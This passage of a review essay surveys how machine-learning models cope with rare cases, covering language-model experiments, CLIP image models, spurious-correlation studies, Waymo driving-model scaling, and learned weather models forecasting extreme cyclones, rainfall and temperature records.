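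Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch that included it, then lost nearly all of it before the next such batch. Wide networks retained enough between these batches to keep improving. When the gaps were longer, networks of every width retained less of the rare task at the end of training, but the drop was much steeper in narrow ones.

They then repeated the tests in real language models, training versions of OLMo with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. OLMo is an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They mixed in a task that ordinary text was very unlikely to contain. They gave each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a secret value from 0 to 99, and the model had to learn from examples which of two tokens had the higher value. In a second task, it had to add the two values and drop any hundreds. Half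 of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training, and the other half served as the test.

The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and also answered correctly on pairs they had not seen. Only the larger models learned to add unseen pairs, and only when the task was frequent. When Huang and colleagues supplied 100 examples every 100 batches, the models ended with a higher loss on the task than when they supplied one example in every batch, even though the average frequency was the same. Short gaps between examples made almost no difference.

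The parameter updates also fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain neurons with the direction that would have improved the injected task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00 ± 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model. Part of this difference arises because random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular, which also produces the factor 1/√d in the Mobileye argument.

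These experiments answer the question about interference for tasks like these, but their rare tasks are not very rare. A full training run has about 50,000 batches, so one example in every ten batches adds up to about 5,000 examples, whereas many rare cases in driving or medicine occur only a few times. The secret values were also arbitrary, so a model could not use the rest of the text to guess them. In the OLMo runs, Huang and colleagues varied frequency and model size but did not systematically vary task complexity. They point out that a developer who wants a particular rare ability may do better to raise its frequency in the training data than to train a larger model.

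### Rare words in a larger corpus

Words are a better test of whether common examples help with rare ones, because a rare noun behaves much like other nouns. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of each of eight language-model designs, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. The models had roughly 125 million parameters.

The test uses pairs of correct sentences that contain words of similar frequency, such as one about a cat sleeping on a mat and another about a boat sailing on the sea. Swapping a noun between the two sentences makes both wrong, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Other parts of the test swap forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

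The models trained on 10 million words were 20.8 percentage points less accurate on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones. For the models trained on 100 million words, the gap was 16.3 points. Among words that had occurred equally often, the models trained on the larger corpus did better, especially on the rarest words.

Competition alone would predict a different result. A word that occurs five times makes up a ten times smaller share of the larger corpus, so by the ranking of Huang and colleagues, a model of the same size should learn it less well. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the extra text helps a model use context, so it can infer more from the five sentences that contain the word. This is an example of transfer, as described in the previous section. Ten times as much text therefore helps with rare words in two ways, because each word occurs more often and the model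 learns more from each occurrence.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each corpus has its own test. The words that occur five times in 100 million differ from those that occur five times in 10 million, and the sentences written for them may be easier or harder to judge. Algayres and colleagues do not know whether the benefit continues in much larger corpora.

They also found that training had not extracted all the useful information from the rare examples. When they placed one training sentence containing the rare noun or verb before the test sentence, accuracy on the swaps between different words rose by about 5 points for words seen fewer than eight times. Adding a training sentence usually lowered accuracy on more frequent words.

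Design also mattered more for rare words. Among the models trained on 100 million words, the difference between the best and worst was 2.1 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones. Two designs that look equally good on common words may therefore differ considerably on rare ones.

### Rare concepts in images

In image recognition, much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a type of model that learns by matching pictures from the web to their captions. A CLIP model can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models can handle new concepts or whether those concepts were already in their training data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five large collections of captioned images and compared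 the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate images.

Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count. If ten times as many pictures of a concept add 8 percentage points of accuracy, for instance, a hundred times as many add 16. This is why the paper describes the need for data as exponential. The result is consistent with the power laws of the previous section, because over a limited range a power law with a small exponent looks almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of the count.

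Udandarao and colleagues did not vary concept frequency themselves, so something else correlated with frequency could have produced the trend. They ruled out one possibility, that frequent concepts have more training images resembling the test images, by analysing a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Its accuracy was much lower, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

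They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since small brown snakes are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among them, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

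Collecting data from a new source may not fill gaps in the training data, because the same concepts tend to be rare across datasets. Correlations between concept counts in different datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though collection and filtering methods differed.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares models of different quality by their effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a changed test minus the accuracy expected from its score on the original test. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in nearly the same way, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang and colleagues cite experiments in which training on random subsets of the data lowered a model's accuracy but left its effective robustness unchanged.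 More images of the same mix therefore improve accuracy but not effective robustness.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested which of them explained its robustness. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The captions made no difference to robustness. They also turned a collection of Flickr photographs into a labelled data set, and models trained on it gained robustness without any captions. They concluded that nearly all of CLIP's advantage came from the greater variety of its training images. The robustness tests used sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions, so they measure how well a model recognizes unfamiliar versions of common things, not how well it recognizes rare things.

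Newer work finds that the frequency of concept combinations also matters. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic pictures that each contained an ImageNet object and something else. The researchers measured how much more often than chance the two concepts occurred together in the training captions. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure and differed by 18% between unusual and usual combinations. A model that recognizes two things separately may therefore still have trouble with a picture of both. Uselis and colleagues found that a greater variety of pairings helps.

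Developers can also change the mix of training data instead of the total amount. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a test with pictures of living species. Limiting each species to 1,000 pictures, which still left 46 million in total, significantly improved recognition of the rare species. The limit removed pictures of common species and added none of rare ones, so the result fits the idea that common examples compete with rare ones.

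### When larger models do worse

In the experiments so far, larger models have done better on rare inputs. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They studied two tasks with a misleading shortcut. One was to tell from celebrity photographs whether a person was blond, and most of the blond people in the training data were women. The other was to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds appeared against water. They measured the error in the group where the model did worst. For the largest models, that group was blond men in the first task and water birds on land in the second.

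| Task | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Water birds and land birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had a lower average error in both tasks but a higher error on the worst group. They made no mistakes on the training pictures of blond men, but what they had learned about those pictures did not carry over to pictures of other blond men.

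The effect depends on the equal weight that Sagawa and colleagues gave each group in training. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. When the groups are weighted equally, a small model can't fit the minority while using the shortcut, so it has to use hair instead. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions.

One experiment tested when larger models do worse, using 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. The large models did best when the groups were equal in size or when random noise replaced the shortcut. Larger models did worse only when the minority group was small enough and the shortcut was informative enough.

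This explains most of the conflict with Huang and colleagues' results. In their experiments, the common tasks use capacity that the rare task needs, but the model doesn't learn a wrong answer to the rare task from them, so extra capacity solves the problem. In the hair task, the model learns a wrong answer for blond men from the common examples, and extra capacity lets it keep that answer. Some rare cases in driving, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, are like the rare task in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The road worker holding a stop sign is like the blond men in the hair task, because the usual response to a stop sign is wrong there.

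The two studies also differed in how they used training data. Huang and colleagues drew fresh examples of their artificial tasks at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained on a fixed set until the large models made no errors on it. A developer who trains many times on the same dozen recordings of a rare hazard is probably closer to the situation Sagawa and colleagues studied.

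Memorising exceptions can be useful. Feldman and Zhang found that memorising a single image could help a model classify a test image that looked much like it. Memorisation helps less when the members of a rare group have little in common except the label.

Later studies confirm the danger but find mixed effects of model size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models often reached perfect accuracy on minority groups in training but did poorly on them in testing. When the simplest shortcuts were available, such as background brightness, models relied on them almost exclusively. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared four sizes of a standard image classifier on seven data sets. Larger models were slightly better overall but not consistently better for the group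 that fared worst.

Results are more favourable for models pretrained on a large and varied dataset. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned such models in several sizes on tasks with shortcuts, after balancing the classes. Larger models often did better on the worst group. Extensive pretraining may give a model useful features that make it depend less on the shortcut, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

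### What scaling does for driving

The largest published experiment on driving comes from Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model receives five seconds of a scene, including road layout, traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, and predicts how up to eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

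The loss fell steadily as Waymo used more computation. The number of parameters should grow in proportion to C^0.63, and the number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44, to give the lowest loss for a computing budget C. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and the best data set about 2.8 times larger. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise the ratio of the exponents as model size needing to grow 1.5 times as fast as data.

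Driving models still need a lot of data. At the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and uses correspondingly more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that recordings are mostly dull stretches, such as driving straight ahead, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common manoeuvres. They did not test this explanation.

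A lower prediction error does not necessarily lead to better driving. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a path and researchers compare it with what the human driver did. The recording continues unchanged whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. If it drifts slightly towards the kerb, it has to continue from there, and small errors can add up to situations that no human driver in the recordings faced.

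Waymo's closed-loop test runs each scenario for 30 simulated seconds, with a decision every tenth of a second. Some of the other road users replay their recorded movements and others react to the car. A scenario counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or travels significantly more or less far than the human driver did. The number of failures fell as computation increased, much as the loss did. This is useful evidence that training on recordings can improve driving decisions, at least in a simulator. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their experiments cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for the driving scores.

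The paper reports the loss separately for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but it gives only a single count of closed-loop failures, with no separate score for rare scenarios. The closed-loop scenarios were chosen to be interesting and diverse, so unusual situations are probably more common in the test than in ordinary driving. Even so, the total doesn't show whether a larger model handles them better. Suppose a test has 10,000 scenarios, 100 of them rare, and a larger model reduces failures from 1,000 to 500. The larger model may still fail in all 100 rare scenarios or may now handle every one of them, and the total would be the same. The count also gives a collision the same weight as an overcautious wait at a junction.

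The curves leave the same question open. A power law fits the results better with an added constant that further scaling does not reduce. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the constant may reflect the inherent unpredictability of traffic, the limited data or the model's simplified view of the scene. In the closed-loop test, it could also reflect rare scenarios in which the models never improve. The data are also less varied than the number of examples suggests, because Waymo cut each half-minute recording into about nine overlapping examples, producing 541 million examples from fewer than 60 million recordings.

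In a side experiment, they trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's own cars. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's staff. A test car encounters many other vehicles, so it can record rare examples such as strange manoeuvres far more often than its own driver performs them. However, Waymo's cars recorded all the observed driving, and recordings from other sources may be less useful.

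Data composition seems to matter in driving, as it does in images. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that used 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 scenario types. Performance improved as a power law with the amount of data, and raising the share of long-tail scenarios brought significant further gains.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human drivers on growing numbers of nine-second scenes from a public Waymo data set. Its performance in closed-loop tests levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. That is only 50 hours of driving, roughly a nine-thousandth of what Baniodeh and colleagues used, so the plateau cannot be a general limit on the usefulness of driving data. Jeon and colleagues did not vary the model's size in these tests, and they left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses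 because of limits in their simulator. The model may have been too small, or the remaining scenes too similar, for additional scenes to help.

They trained a second model by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error in the simulator. This model had far fewer collisions than the one trained by imitation, and it used at most 10,000 scenes. Trial and error can expose a model to the results of its own mistakes, which recordings of competent drivers seldom contain.

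Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the models had learned about other traffic. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict from a network's internal activity where another vehicle will be in one to four seconds. If it predicts this better than a probe on the raw input does, the network's internal activity captures something about that vehicle's movement. As they added data, the imitator's probe results improved most for vehicles going straight and those with no clear type of movement, and much less for turning and reversing vehicles. This breakdown is the closest either study comes to scoring unusual cases separately, but it measures predictions inside the model, not collisions.

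In scenes that ended in a collision, both models registered the other vehicle strongly only in the last second, too late to avoid it. This suggests that the models failed to anticipate danger, but the sample exaggerates the failure because Jeon and colleagues looked only at collisions, leaving out dangerous encounters that a model recognised early and avoided. The reinforcement-learning model also had so few collisions that much of its analysis rests on little data.

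They then altered the networks' internal predictions about other vehicles and checked whether the planned path changed. The path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitator and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model. Correcting a wrong prediction often restored a sensible plan, so wrong predictions caused some of the failures. Training data with more dangerous movements by other vehicles might therefore help, though the study did not test this.

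Jeon and colleagues also tested the models on a scene with all the other vehicles removed, which was unusual in their data. Both models left the road more often, although driving should have been easier. They had evidently learned to rely on the presence of other cars, perhaps as a guide to where the road went. The effect weakened as the training data grew, so here more data of the same mix made a model more reliable in an unfamiliar setting, even though no one had collected examples of it.

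That result is for empty roads and may not hold for a stopped school bus or a mattress in the road. To measure how more training data affects performance on such hazards, researchers would have to count how often each hazard occurs in the training set and score performance on it separately as the set grows, which neither driving study did.

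## Weather forecasting: tests on storms and records outside the training data

Weather researchers can remove some storms or temperatures from the training data and retrain the model, a test that neither driving study made. They know what the data contain because most developers of learned weather models train on the same public record of the atmosphere. They can also compare the retrained model's forecasts with those of models that calculate the weather from physical laws.

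### Learned and physics-based models

Physics-based models such as the GFS, the main American global model, start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and use equations to calculate how wind, moisture and heat will move (Michigan Public, 2025). They have to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thunderstorm, and these approximations can be poor in extreme weather. But the equations do not limit them to conditions that have occurred before.

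In a learned model, a neural network replaces the equations. Developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six or twelve hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses its own prediction as the next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

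Learned weather models now beat physics-based models on most average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two types on extremes. It notes that GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Those measures are averages over the globe and every day of the test period.

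Forecasting centres already use learned models alongside physics-based ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites ECMWF's announcement that an ensemble version of its own learned model, AIFS, became operational in 2025. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used learned models in its real-time work that same year, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). One of them was a Google DeepMind model for tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific.

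### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

In a data ablation, researchers remove chosen examples from the training data, retrain the model and see what it then gets wrong. Because they control what is missing, they can attribute a failure to the missing examples more confidently than if they compared finished models that differ in many ways.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only on weaker cyclones could forecast a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little computing power to train, though each training run still took about a week on four high-end processors.

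The complete training data consisted of global snapshots, six hours apart, from 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared four reduced versions of the data:

- For the global ablation, they removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data.
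- For the control, they removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong cyclones.
- For the two regional ablations, they removed the strong cyclones of only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each reduced version and five on the complete data, 25 in all, because models that start from different random parameters end up somewhat different. They tested the models on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. Each model made 51 forecasts of every storm from slightly different starting conditions.

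Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the effect of the global ablation. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The control models and the models trained on the complete data forecast this intensification about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5 pressure. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on these models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

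The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts at a point where a storm was already stronger than any in the reduced data, the models predicted that it would weaken. These errors are false negatives, the most dangerous kind for a warning service, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

The usual scores showed none of this. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones about as well as the others. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, because cyclones are steered by large-scale winds that are not rare.

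The control models were trained without a quarter of the data, but they did as well on the strongest storms as the models trained on all of it. Their training data still included every strong cyclone, so the result doesn't show how many a model needs.

The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the models with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types.

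Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 Western Pacific test storms, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. They matched the models trained on the complete data on 3 of those storms. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also recovered part of the lost skill in that basin. The models could apply what they had learned about strong storms to a new region, a kind of transfer the theory leaves open, but they could not infer how strong storms behave from weaker ones.

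The global ablation is a severe test because the models trained on storms no stronger than 988 hPa and had to forecast storms below 970 hPa, about two categories stronger. Most real records exceed the old ones by much less. The median forecast reached about 980 hPa, so the models went slightly beyond their training data but still fell short of 970 hPa. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in essentially the same way, but the team tested only FourCastNet, and only on tropical cyclones.

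The researchers also tested whether the models failed because their forecasts were physically inconsistent. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient, the Earth's rotation and the curved path of the air together determine the wind speed. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts violated this relationship whether or not the models had been trained on strong cyclones, so the violation can't explain why only the models trained without them failed. The result also suggests that making a model's forecasts satisfy the relationship might not be enough to fix the problem.

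### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested trained models on real records instead of removing training data. They divided all land except Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over the period 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these extremes in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

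These counts are larger than the number of independent events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells and on several days. Not every record is dangerous, since an unusually warm January afternoon also counts. The test is still far broader than one based on a handful of famous disasters. The heat records make up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures scored over land that year, so they barely affect the average score.

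Across all the data, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges. They and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, also forecast wind better. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than all three at almost every range. Its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

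The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. They also predicted too few records. HRES underestimated the largest heat and wind records too, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

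Choosing test cases by their outcome creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who forecasts record heat every day will score very well if only days with record heat are tested, because false alarms on other days don't count. A more cautious and generally more accurate forecaster will score worse. In principle, HRES could have scored best simply by overpredicting extremes.

Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether selecting cases by outcome had favored models that exaggerate extremes. Errors over all days were similar in size for all the models and gave no sign that any of them exaggerated extremes. They also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. A model that constantly forecasts records has high recall but low precision. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the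 same recall. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though this check leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

Selection also complicates the finding that errors grow with the margin. Developers trained these learned models to minimise squared or absolute error. When the outcome is uncertain, the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes for squared error and their median for absolute error. On the days that turn out most extreme, such a forecast will be too moderate even if the model has learned all it could. This effect should be smallest a day or two ahead, when there is little uncertainty, but HRES had its largest lead at that range, so the effect alone is an unlikely explanation.

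Failure to extrapolate may explain only part of the error. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year 2020. Its training data therefore included that year's records, but it still forecast them less accurately than HRES. Some of the error may come from how the model learns rare values, even when its training data contain them.

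The choice of reference data also matters. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of current conditions at the start of each forecast. For a direct comparison, they scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that analysis, and HRES still performed best. But using the analysis for all the models raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235, perhaps because it has a finer grid. They did not use measurements from weather stations, and they left out rainfall because ERA5 represents it poorly.

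How much the shortfall matters depends on how people use the forecast. Messori and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis of extreme temperature and wind in which HRES caught more of the extremes and AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and AIFS where protection is expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both types of model in parallel and suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data.

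### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

Forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 seem at first to contradict these results. In ERA5, rainfall over an area 100 km across around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the training-data maximum of 33 mm for that area. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm at five days.

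Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could predict Dubai's unprecedented rainfall. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and predicts a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere and applies what it learned to Dubai. The training data contained many such storms at similar latitudes, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

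To test this explanation, they changed the training data so that storms of the same type outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged and fine-tuned GraphCast on the modified dataset. The new model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns of the 2024 storm, but its rainfall forecast fell to just over 30 mm.

This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns from other places to Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model could not extrapolate, because the altered data still contained severe storms, but with falsely low rainfall, which trained the model to predict too little rain. The FourCastNet ablation removed all such examples from the training data. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the severe storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

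The same study also tested GraphCast on five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023. Each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is within the range of the training data, but the five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. So although GraphCast can forecast an event that is new to a place, it can badly underestimate one that is rare, but not unprecedented, worldwide.

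Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and training them on squared error makes the problem worse. A model that predicts a downpour in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, for the rain that did not fall there and for the rain it missed nearby. Spreading moderate rain over both places brings a smaller penalty. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, which was above the local maximum in its training data, so the rarity of the event cannot explain all of the earlier underestimate. More examples of heavy rain would not necessarily remove smoothing, because it comes from the training method.

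Physics-based models also have mixed results on such events. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had predicted the Dubai storm quite accurately. But *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong* (2025) reports that, for the record rain of August 2025, ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the rain band but mostly forecast only 50 to 70 mm a day near the city, far too little.

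### Probabilistic models and recent hurricane seasons

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and FourCastNet are deterministic: they produce a single forecast from each starting state. Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble of forecasts and are trained to match the whole range of possible outcomes. If a cyclone may turn either left or right, a deterministic model does best by predicting something in between, often with weakened winds. A probabilistic model can predict a full-strength cyclone that turns left in some forecasts and right in others.

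Chalumeau and colleagues compared three probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For the 2025 storms, they used Google DeepMind's FGN and an operational version of its older model GenCast. They scored tracks by the probability each ensemble gave to the area around the storm's actual position. FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast beat it on 78%.

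The test left out another 12 storms from 2025 because too few forecasts in at least one ensemble produced a recognisable cyclone. This probably did not favour FGN, since about 79% of its forecasts contained the right storm, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble. The test also included only storms that had formed, so it did not measure false alarms. Another benchmark, TCBench, gave a different ranking in January 2026. Chalumeau and colleagues report that an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles in that benchmark, though the models, seasons and scoring were different.

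FGN and GenCast both underestimated the storms' peak winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned ensembles also had too little spread, and the actual wind was too often stronger than in any of their forecasts. Their storms were still plausible in that stronger winds tended to go with lower pressure.

Some of this weakness probably comes from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones even more than FGN and GenCast do, and fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the bias. A model that learned ERA5 perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak, and more years of the same data would not help.

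The hurricane seasons provide a separate check, because NHC compares every forecast with its best estimate of what each storm did. Cangialosi and colleagues give the following average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, with track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km) and maximum wind errors in knots (1.85 km/h).

| Forecast | Track, 2 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
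| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 65.2 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 35.3 |
| GFS, physics-based | 78.9 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| HFAI, physics-based regional hurricane model | 71.9 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 21.8 |

Google's model was clearly better than the global physics-based models at forecasting both track and intensity two days ahead. At five days, it was about level with the regional hurricane model on intensity. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts, and the comparison omits the first two storms of the season, for which Google's forecasts were not available. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model had the lowest track errors from two to five days ahead, but regional hurricane models beat it on intensity from 60 hours onwards.

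CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, says that Google's model uses the FGN design, so its good intensity scores are surprising given the weaker scores in Chalumeau and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that Google's cyclone model had additional training data. According to *Google's AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*, it was trained on both reconstructed weather and a specialised database of the tracks, intensity and size of past cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues took their winds from FGN's general weather forecasts, whose grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre.

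Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model forecast the tracks of the 2025 storms better than ECMWF's physics-based model but had no skill on intensity. The two learned models also differ in design, so it is not yet known how much of the difference in their intensity forecasts comes from the database. If the database is the main cause, better measurements of storms already in the record improved intensity forecasts more than adding storms of the same kind would have.

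The 2025 Atlantic season included three Category 5 hurricanes. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (Local 10, 2025) reports that Google's forecasts gave NHC staff the confidence to issue unusually aggressive warnings before the strongest, Melissa, reached Jamaica. But most of the forecasts in a seasonal average are less dramatic. Storms were intensifying rapidly in only about 10% of the Atlantic cases. NHC's separate comparison for those cases pools three seasons, but Google launched its model only in June 2025.

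Results for 2026 are still partial. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September, Google's model had predicted storm intensity about as accurately as NHC's official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted combination of several models that corrects for their past errors.

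Combining learned and physics-based models also works for rainfall, because learned models are good at predicting where weather systems will be and physics-based models are good at representing their peak intensity. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which researchers forecast the July 2023 North China floods by feeding large-scale forecasts from Pangu-Weather into a detailed regional physics-based model. This produced useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 mm up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecasts came from the GFS.

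The cyclone results do not contradict the findings of Sun and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. ERA5 contains many strong cyclones, so most of the 2025 storms were new examples of a kind already in the training data, whereas the FourCastNet ablation and the records test covered strengths outside it. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because these models learn from the same history, but did not test any.

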